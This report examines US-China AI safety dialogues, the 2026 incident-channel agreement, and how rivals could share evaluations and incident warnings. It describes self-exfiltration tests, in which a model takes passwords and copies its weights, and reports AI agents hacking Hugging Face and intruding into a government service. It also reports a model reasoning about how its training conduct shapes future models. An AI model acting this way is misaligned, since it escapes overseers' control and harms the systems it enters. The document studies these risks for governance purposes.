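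Scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or unduly increase its own power. It should not substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It should also not mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things. The signatories cited scientific and governmental cooperation during the Cold War as a precedent.

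Participants at a meeting in Venice that September proposed that national AI safety authorities agree on incident reporting and emergency plans. Another meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with keeping advanced AI under human control.

Some of the Chinese participants have good access to their government. Fu Ying has taken part in these dialogues and the talks with Brookings. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, received a personal letter from Xi in June 2024, though it was about his teaching at Tsinghua. A month later the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. The Beijing statement may have contributed to that decision, but Chinese regulators had already been writing AI rules for several years.

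Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which about thirty governments commissioned. In May 2026 an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy institutes, cited the report as evidence that AI was advancing rapidly. No private channel was therefore needed for Bengio's findings to reach the Chinese policy debate, because governments had commissioned and published the report.

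### From California to Geneva

| Date | Experts | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua begin their dialogue | |
| October 2023 | Scientists hold the first International Dialogue on AI Safety | |
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
| March 2024 | Scientists in Beijing propose red lines | |
| May 2024 | A Track II group meets in Thailand | Officials hold one round of talks in Geneva |
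| September 2024 | Scientists in Venice propose incident reporting | |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi endorse human control of nuclear weapons use |
| May 2026 | Chinese experts propose communication about AI incidents | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start an AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | | The governments hold a first round and agree on an incident channel |
| November 2026 | | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

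Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. One participant in the meeting in Thailand told DefenseScoop, on condition of anonymity, that AI would probably not have been among the summit's seven results without unofficial (Track II) dialogues. He thought the subject was so complicated that officials needed time to get comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders.

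That claim is plausible, and is the most specific anyone has made for these dialogues. But it comes from an unnamed participant, and both leaders were also hearing about the subject from other sources. ChatGPT had made AI a public issue a year earlier. Two weeks before the summit, both governments had signed a declaration on AI risks at a British government conference at Bletchley Park.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Hass calls them "shambolic". He says the Biden administration had not done the diplomatic preparation, so the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. In its account of the meeting, China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The governments did not hold a second round.

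By then, American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI for more than four years, and some of them were briefing officials. If those discussions were meant to help each government learn what the other wanted to talk about, they failed at the first opportunity. Track II talks did little to prepare officials to negotiate, though they may have helped put AI on the leaders' agenda.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

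On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI risk. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter about AI safety in China, describes the statement as a product of the Geneva talks.

Experts in Track II meetings had discussed AI in nuclear command for years. But the United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The idea therefore reached Beijing as an American government proposal, just as William Foster's proposal to limit missile defences had reached Moscow in 1964. Experts may have helped Chinese officials see it as harmless, but no public record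 confirms this.

The promise also required little of either government. Neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war, and the statement included no way to check what either side was doing. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, suggested in May 2026 that the two countries turn the promise into detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree which uses are unacceptable. He calls these limits "red lines" too, but they are unrelated to the five from Beijing, and anyone tracing the phrase between texts could easily be misled.

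### The agreements of 2026

Official talks on AI stopped for two years after Geneva. In October 2025 Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce, and Chinese experts soon began asking for the AI talks to resume. Zhao Hai of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at Davos in January 2026. Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. They may have been trying to persuade their government, or preparing others for a decision it had already made.

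Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, according to the same newsletter. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen.

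The first round took place in New York around 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry described the dialogue in Global Times as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent then told journalists the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

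Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Before the leaders met, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards and human control. The agreement they reached provides for a dialogue and a warning line but sets no limits on AI, so Trump had little to object to.

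*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' official texts, which match closely. Each government announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it AI. Another exchange is promised "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text.

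Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the term, so the governments still had no settled name for the technology after seven years of unofficial work on shared definitions.

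### Did the November dialogue meet?

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, which was meant to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to a longer version of the report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

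A week later, on 17 November, the talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination on the safety risks of AI, and for keeping the technology under human control. The readout does not mention the dialogue or the channel. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship in general, rather than for AI specifically.

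Trump told NBC afterwards that both men thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it.

The official Chinese account does not show that the promised November exchange took place, and Trump's remarks do not show that he and Xi agreed on anything specific. In September the two governments agreed to create an incident channel, but no public evidence shows that it is ready for use or that anyone has used it.

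### Comparing the texts

Several ideas appeared in unofficial texts before they appeared in official ones.

| Idea | Unofficial version | Official version | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons use | Track II discussions of AI in nuclear command | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Weak, because Western governments had promised it in 2022 |
| A line for AI incidents | Venice statement, September 2024; Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong, May 2026 | Agreement of September 2026 | Resemblance |
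| Exchanges on testing models | Track II guidelines, 2024; Xiao and Cai, May 2026 | Bessent's plan of November 2026 | Resemblance |
| AI under human control | Shanghai statement, July 2025 | Xi, September and November 2026 | Weak, because a Chinese committee used the phrase in 2021 |
| Bans on self-copying AI and the other red lines | Beijing statement, March 2024 | None | None |

The incident channel is the most promising case. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre and a leading Chinese participant in the dialogue with Brookings, wrote on 12 May 2026 that a sweeping agreement was unrealistic. She recommended narrow measures, including technical exchanges on evaluating AI and ways to communicate about AI-related incidents. One reason she gave was that a country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, the same problem the players of Green-Land and Blue-Land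 had faced. Two days later Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning.

Four months later the governments agreed on an incident channel, but Bessent said that the United States had proposed it. If the idea came from Xiao, a Chinese expert, it must have reached American officials somehow, perhaps through former officials at Brookings. This is possible, because American participants in such talks do brief their old colleagues, but nobody has produced evidence that it happened.

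American officials could also have found the idea in simpler places. RAND suggested in 2025 that incident reporting would be a safer subject than shared technology in talks with China, and the 1963 hotline and 1971 accident agreement are well known in Washington. The September agreement describes the channel in only a few words, with no unusual phrase or detail that could identify a source.

The phrase about human control is easier to trace and has a different source. In 2021 Xue Lan's committee published ethical guidelines saying that AI should always remain under human control. China's foreign ministry used almost the same words in an international initiative in October 2023, and Xi used them in 2026. The wording probably spread from Chinese advisers to their own government without help from foreign colleagues. The government was already using it before the Shanghai statement, whose signatories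 may have been using language they knew Beijing would accept.

### Why the talks resumed

The improvement in relations best explains the timing of the official talks. The governments agreed to talk about AI at a summit in 2023 and again at a summit in 2026, seven months after their trade truce. They held no formal meetings on AI between the Geneva talks and the 2026 summit. AI also appears to be one part of a wider bargain. The 2026 dialogue is part of the trade talks, under a treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for the economy. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the year's earlier summits, along with tariff reductions and an extension of the truce.

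Rising capabilities, rather than warmer relations, help explain why the leaders chose AI. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations pointed to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a sign of how fast the risks were growing. Bessent's worry about terrorists and criminals getting powerful models makes sense only if the models can do serious harm. Hass said in July that AI's ability to strengthen cyberattacks seemed to be the most pressing concern on both sides.

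But more capable models alone were not enough to bring the governments together, since AI advanced quickly during the two years when they were not talking about it. This fits a combination of Haas's and Risse's theories. Haas expected leaders to want expert advice when something new makes them unsure, and Risse expected ideas to have influence only when leaders are receptive. In 2026 the leaders faced a new danger and had a relationship in which they could discuss it.

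Near-disasters prompted several of the Cold War agreements, and one nearly prompted an AI agreement between the United States and China. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents from OpenAI, working together without human direction, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack was much like what the scientists in Beijing had wanted to forbid. Lim and Kok write that calls for independent safety evaluations and common standards became more urgent after such incidents.

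Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to set up a dialogue, and Chinese experts had proposed an incident channel the same month, so the hack cannot explain the decision to hold a dialogue or the idea of the channel. It may have helped persuade the American government to propose a channel in September, though Bessent did not say so in his published remarks. The hack did not involve China, so it was more like a serious accident in another country's reactor than the Cuban missile crisis.

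### Accusations and chips

Relations were tense in some respects. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. They meant distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later, Bessent and He met in New York and discussed the incident channel.

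The same thing happened in November. On the 6th, Vice Premier He expressed "serious concern" to Bessent about recent American trade restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). On the 16th, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and talked about guardrails.

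So the governments were able to discuss AI safety while taking new hostile measures against each other over AI. That is some evidence against Gray's claim that such agreements become possible only when nobody needs them, but it is weak because neither side gave up anything. Gray was writing about limits on weapons, and a phone line doesn't limit them. Grieco's theory of relative gains fits better. A warning about a runaway AI system helps both countries about equally, whereas every advanced chip sold to China may help it catch up.

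The accusations could still damage the talks. Cai wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into safety rules that the United States defined alone, and that AI security should not become a pretext for restricting scientific exchange or open-source models. If Chinese officials see safety talks as another kind of export control, they will have good reason to reveal as little as possible.

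### Does an alert need trust?

Two analysts who spoke to Lim and Kok in September disagreed about how much the governments could do without trusting each other. Sun Chenghao said that an alert system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", because it rests on their shared vulnerability. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side find out what had happened before reacting.

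George Chen, a partner at the American consultancy The Asia Group, was pleased with the New York meeting but expected less from it. "The substance will come only after mutual trust is built," he said. In November he told Ng that the two governments might start with something easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust, which is the argument Mitrany made about disease control.

Chen and Sun were partly talking about different things. Chen had in mind subjects such as distillation and AI weapons, where a government would have to give something up, while Sun was talking about a line for warnings. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline eight months after nearly going to war, which supports Sun's view that rivals can create such a line. But they may not use it. Chinese leaders did not take Clinton's calls in 1999.

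Anyone who answers still has to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose an AI system from one country disrupts the other's power grid, and the victim thinks accident and attack equally likely. The system's owner then sends a message calling it an accident. Perhaps 90 per cent of governments that had an accident would do that, but so would 60 per cent of attackers, to avoid retaliation. Out of 100 cases, 45 of the 50 accidents and 30 of the 50 attacks would produce a message. Since 45 of those 75 messages would be true, receiving one raises the chance that it was an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent.

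A warning that arrives before the damage is more convincing because it gives the victim time to defend itself, which would undermine an attack. If 80 per cent of governments that lost control of a system would send such a warning, but only 10 per cent of attackers would, the chance that it was an accident rises to 40 in 45, or 89 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that both men are partly right. A government can believe an early and useful warning without much trust, but to believe a late explanation it needs either trust or evidence it can check.

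Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel was well within reach as a way to build confidence, and that the question was whether the two sides would use it effectively. He also noted that companies have no part in it. This could matter a great deal, because a company would usually be the first to know that its model had caused an accident.

### Order, transmission and counterfactual

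The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua began before the thaw, four years before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and six years before the trade truce. Trade negotiators were working on a partial deal in the autumn of 2019, but relations got much worse soon after it was signed, and the dialogue continued. It is an example of safety cooperation starting before relations improved only if its discussions count as safety cooperation. The drafting of guidelines for military AI, in the series that Shanahan joined, is a stronger candidate, and it was also under way before the California meeting.

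The International Dialogues on AI Safety are weaker evidence that scientists can build cooperation before political relations improve. They began only weeks before the California summit, after senior American officials had resumed visits to Beijing that summer. They came well before the thaw of 2025 and 2026, but the governments had also held their own talks before that thaw.

Nobody can yet say whether the dialogues pass the transmission test. Experts have briefed officials, and one participant says that this got AI onto the agenda in 2023. The content and date of Xiao's proposal are also consistent with its having influenced a decision. But no available document or named official links any of this to a decision. Such evidence may exist in briefing papers in Washington or Beijing, and an official who worked on the September agreement could settle much of the question in one interview.

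The counterfactual test is even further from being settled. My guess is that the two governments would have agreed to a dialogue and a warning line in 2026 without any unofficial talks, because the leaders wanted results from their summits and the idea was obvious. The experts' contribution may become clearer when officials have to decide what counts as an incident and how to compare tests, because the experts have worked on those details for years and the governments have not. In October, experts at Brookings were already discussing practical ways to conduct the official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

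The next few months may also show how far the AI talks depend on politics. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. As long as the meeting stays on course and the truce holds, it is impossible to tell whether the AI talks could survive without good relations. If the truce breaks down and American and Chinese officials keep discussing AI accidents, they will have done what American and Soviet naval officers did in 1980, when they met in Moscow five months after the invasion of Afghanistan.

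## Feasibility studies of joint AI evaluations and incident reports

American and Chinese officials now have to decide what to compare in their AI talks and what to warn each other about. Comparing and warning are both risky. A government can learn from an evaluation how dangerous an AI model is, but people who can find a model's dangerous abilities also know something about how to bring them out. An accident report can help a rival defend itself or reveal a weakness it could attack. Several researchers have tried to work out how much two rivals could safely share.

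### The safest kinds of joint research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., April 2025) describes four ways that joint safety research could hurt a participating country. The research could make the most advanced AI more powerful everywhere, because some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful. It could help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets, such as the layout of computer networks that researchers must study to judge the danger of AI cyberattacks. And a partner could sabotage the work, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

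They then rated four kinds of research for each risk.

| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
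| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a company used to train one. They scored well because the two sides can limit a check to facts they have already agreed to disclose. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn how its owner protects it, and a partner could build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. One remedy is to develop the tools in public and pay outsiders to find flaws.

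Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). They scored best because writing them mostly means recording what both sides know. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own products.

These ratings are reasoned judgements, because nobody has measured how much such projects leak. Some of the researchers also have a stake in the answer. Two work at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and a third, Yoshua Bengio, helped convene those dialogues.

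The study did not compare benefits, so "suitable" here means only that the risks are low. Protocols are safe partly because they reveal little. By Kydd's reasoning, agreeing on them would therefore build little trust.

### Common ground in the documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the United States and China already agree. They read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards and company reports, and sorted 430 relevant passages by subject. Two researchers then graded the overlap on each subject, settling disagreements by discussion. They called it strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the material pointed to different views.

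| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Bias, dangerous abilities, weak cybersecurity, failure in unusual conditions, models nobody can explain | Evaluations, attacks by testers, outside audits, registration, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, legal liability, limits on data and computing power |

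The strong overlaps are mostly on subjects unlikely to concern a defence ministry. On dangerous abilities, the two countries used similar words for different things. In American documents, the question was how much an AI model adds to what someone could already learn online about making a weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals, but treated this as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A draft Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft omitted them.

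The findings are also dated. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive branch documents. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that American policy on matters such as technical standards has changed less between presidents than the speeches suggest.

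Researchers who compare texts can also mistake shared vocabulary for agreement. Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, points out that Xi Jinping called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American reader may take this phrase to mean protecting users, but it can also mean protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. Negotiators would need to test a shared definition on examples before relying on it.

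### What each part of an evaluation gives away

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two kinds of dangerous ability. Offensive abilities, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon, help a user harm others. Evasive abilities help a model escape human control, for instance by copying itself to a server its developer does not run. Guest and Williams think rivals can share tests for evasive abilities more safely, because it is hard to see how a country could weaponize a model that escapes its control.

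An evaluation also has several parts, which a government could share separately.

| Part | Example | What sharing it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What counts as serious help with a weapon | Little, though a new definition may hint at a new ability |
| Methods | The number of trials; the prompts that get a model's best performance | Nothing much for the number of trials, but the prompts could make a rival's model more capable |
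| Test set | The questions and their answers | Dangerous knowledge, and a target for anyone who wants to build the ability |
| Results | A model's score | How strong the model is, and where it is weak |
| Model access | Running the model, or receiving its weights | Its abilities directly; with the weights, a rival has the model itself |

Even discussing evaluation methods can reveal sensitive information. If a company mentions that it has begun testing for a particular ability, a rival may guess that the company's newest model is close to having it. Technology can help protect some other kinds of information. Bucknall and colleagues cite early work on sealed computing environments, in which testers can run an evaluation while keeping their questions private.

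### A biological test

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model would help amateurs make a biological weapon. They recruit 80 people with no laboratory training and set them a harmless task that needs similar skills. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Four of the 40 people without the model succeed, compared with 12 of the 40 with it. The success rate is 30 per cent with the model rather than 10 per cent, a gain of 20 percentage points.

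With groups this small, the true gain could plausibly be from about 3 to 37 points. With 400 people in each group and the same rates, the range would narrow to about 15 to 25 points. American and Chinese evaluators who each ran the small study on the same model could therefore easily disagree about whether it exceeded a 15-point limit.

The two sides could agree on the size of the groups, who counts as an amateur, and the limit without revealing anything about weapons. They would keep secret which real pathogens the harmless task stands for, where the model helped most, and which prompts produced its best answers. Each could report only whether a model was above or below the limit, which would reveal less to a rival than the score.

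Scientists in rival states would first have to agree on what to measure. Under the "content security" approach, evaluators check whether a model gives a forbidden answer. A model might fail that test for repeating a fact about poisons from a school textbook, even if the answer gives an amateur no extra help.

### A loss-of-control test

To test for loss of control, evaluators can put a model in a sealed imitation of a company's network and give it an ordinary task. They record whether it uses a password it was not given, reaches an outside server, copies its weights there and runs the copy. They tell the model to escape in some runs to measure whether it can, and leave escape out of the instructions in others to measure whether it tries without being told to.

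Evaluations can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model tries to escape in 1 per cent of runs, 100 runs have a 37 per cent chance of including no attempt. With 300 runs, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. A rival government can therefore learn little from a report of "no attempts" that omits the number of runs.

Evaluators could share the steps, the scoring and the number of runs, but they would have good reason to withhold the software flaws that the model exploited. Guest and Williams noted that even tests of evasive abilities might help someone build more capable AI agents. That concern has grown since 2024. A model that can break out of one network has much of the skill it needs to break into another, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The distinction between evasive and offensive abilities still helps evaluators choose which tests to discuss first, but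 they can no longer assume that every test of evasive abilities is safe to share.

### Testing that already happens

Friendly governments test AI models together. The American and British AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. In November 2024, an international network of such institutes ran a pilot exercise using British and Singaporean testing software. The exercise covered subjects such as general knowledge and performance in different languages, which are much less sensitive than weapons.

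China does not belong to the network. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret this exclusion in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Joint tests among allies are useful practice, but they are weak evidence that rivals could do the same.

American and Chinese researchers have also written AI safety papers together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on these papers, though most American papers had no foreign author. In May 2025, researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, published the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. It does not commit any government to anything.

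Outsiders can test many Chinese models without an agreement, because the developers publish the weights. The safety organisation Apollo Research tested GLM-5.3 this way in October 2026. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* reports that the model sometimes reasoned, without prompting, about how its conduct in training would affect later models. In these cases it appeared to favour the goals it attributed to its developers. Apollo warned that a model with harmful goals could reason in the same way.

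That is a significant finding about loss of control, and it required no negotiation. But outsiders can examine only what a company releases, so they cannot test a model still in development or learn of an accident the company has kept quiet.

Chinese evaluators have no such access to the strongest American models. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in software. By July 2026 the American government had restricted Mythos 5, the model's successor, to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander advise leaving model access off the agenda. In Grieco's terms, mutual access would now give China the larger gain, because American evaluators can already download most Chinese models.

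### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel needs a threshold for when officials should send a warning. In September Scott Bessent described the channel's subject as AI incidents that could threaten national security. By November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the plan was to cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. A terrorist's misuse of a third country's model might meet the September description but not the November one.

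A channel can become useless if the threshold for sending warnings is too low. Suppose companies record 10,000 unusual events a year, of which 10 are dangerous. If officials recognise 9 of the 10 but also send warnings about 1 per cent of the harmless events, they will send about 109 warnings, and only about one in 12 will concern a dangerous event. If they still recognise those 9 but send warnings about only 0.1 per cent of the harmless events, nearly half of the warnings will.

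Rules on which incidents to report are hard to word, as one case shows. EconoTimes reported that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached anyone's individual records. If the service had been Chinese, officials could have argued either way about whether the entry threatened national security. A rule covering any unauthorised entry into the other government's computers would have avoided that argument.

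A notice should give the recipient enough information to act. It might include the time, the networks affected, what the AI system is doing, whether its owner has stopped it, and how to block it. The recipient can check such details against its own records, so it does not have to rely on the sender's honesty. The notice does not need to explain how the model works or name the company.

The people at each end of a reporting channel need enough technical knowledge to understand a warning and enough authority to act on it, even at night. A May 2026 analysis from Fudan University pointed out that the trade negotiators who coordinate the AI talks already meet often. However, few of them will know how to contain a runaway AI agent. MacCarthy and Schonander think a similar mismatch spoiled the 2024 Geneva talks, when the United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent political and foreign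 policy officials. They recommend sending both kinds.

A government can warn another country quickly only if companies must report incidents to it quickly. A California law of 2025 gave AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the authorities, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fifteen days is far too slow for warning another country, though it may suit a regulator. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Those requirements could include preparing to report incidents.

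Confidentiality matters because a notice may describe a flaw that the recipient could exploit, and because companies will be slow to report incidents if they expect the reports to become public. The governments could agree to keep notices secret and use them only for defence, but neither could check that the other's intelligence agencies weren't exploiting the flaws.

Finally, the two sides need a way to establish what happened, and they need to practice using the line. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to get used to talking before an emergency. Regular test messages and a yearly review would help, as reviews between the American and Soviet navies did.

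### One incident, step by step

In this invented example, an American company's AI agent leaves a test environment and enters the computers of a Chinese port.

| Time | What happens | What the September agreement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent copies files but does no visible damage | Whether this is an incident |
| 1 hour | The company cuts the agent's access but cannot rule out a second copy | Whether the company must tell its government, and how soon |
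| 3 hours | An American official decides to warn Beijing | Who decides, and who staffs the line |
| 4 hours | The official sends the addresses the agent used and instructions for blocking it | What a notice must contain |
| 5 hours | A Chinese official alerts the port, which blocks the addresses and finds the second copy | Whether the recipient must reply, and who may see the notice |
| 2 weeks | Both sides compare records of what the agent did | Whether either owes the other an explanation |

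Delay is most dangerous in the first four hours. If the port discovers the agent before the warning arrives, Chinese officials may take it for an American spying operation and doubt any later explanation. The American official may hesitate to send the warning because it could reveal the flaw that let the agent in. Sending the addresses immediately and discussing the flaw later would protect the port without revealing much.

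Nothing the two governments have published settles any of the items in the right-hand column. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose.

Officials could also choose the wrong channel. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the September summit also produced a plan to strengthen crisis communication between the two militaries. If a military drone's AI system malfunctioned, officials could lose time deciding whether to use the AI channel or the military one.

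### The Paris Call

In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They too agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

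| | US-China channel | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who has agreed | The two governments | Six governments and ten companies |
| Who is missing | Companies | The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta |
| Deadline for an alert | None published | None |

Some of the companies that would discover an accident are part of the Paris Call, while the channel connects the two governments most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. In the port example, OpenAI or Anthropic might have promised to alert France but have no clear obligation to get a warning to China. An American rule requiring companies to tell Washington at least as quickly as they tell other signatories would close part of that gap.

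### Objections and replies

Critics worry that safety talks will leak useful knowledge to China. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that each side can share only the methods it chooses, without bargaining for something in return. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told EconoTimes that the governments might start by sharing technical information that isn't sensitive, though he thought distrust could hinder even that.

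This reply works for definitions and study designs, but experts most want to discuss sensitive subjects. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from unofficial AI dialogues to rate 12 topics for feasibility and value. Weapons threats, biological safeguards and the danger from terrorists and criminals had among the highest combined scores. Bucknall and colleagues had found that evaluations in such areas risk passing on specialist weapons knowledge. Governments can avoid part of this problem by discussing limits and safeguards while keeping the test questions secret.

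Kimmel's poll also gives a reason for modest expectations. The former officials thought only two topics had a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Participants in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll's thirteen respondents were chosen through personal contacts and cannot represent either profession, but the former officials' doubts deserve some weight because they had negotiated with China.

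Deception is a harder problem for warnings than for exchanges of test methods. A side gains little by reporting a false test score if the other doesn't relax its precautions in response. A false warning can do more harm, because the recipient has to respond. One side might send a warning to disguise an attack as an accident, or to see how the other reacts. This is another reason to prefer notices with details that the recipient can check before it acts.

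Others fear that Beijing will use long negotiations to delay measures it dislikes. Kimmel takes this seriously, but replies that disputes such as export controls can stay in their existing economic channels. Washington has so far kept export controls separate from the safety talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip controls were not part of Bessent's September proposal, and the United States tightened its chip limits again in November. There is therefore no visible sign that China has delayed chip controls this way. The objection would be stronger if Congress or the White House began to postpone safety rules for American companies until China accepted similar ones.

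Some Americans want the talks to achieve more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours agreements that would limit China's AI development and place modest limits on American models. MacCarthy and Schonander think that would turn an exchange of advice into arms control, which requires more trust than the two countries have. A 2015 agreement supports their caution. Xi and Barack Obama agreed not to support the theft of business secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the promise unenforceable because it depended on intent, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. An incident rule based on what an AI system did, and to whose computers, would be easier to apply.

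A political crisis could still stop the exchange. In 2022 China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a tariff dispute could interrupt it too. The two governments could reduce this risk by giving the warning line its own staff and stating in writing that it will stay open when other talks stop.
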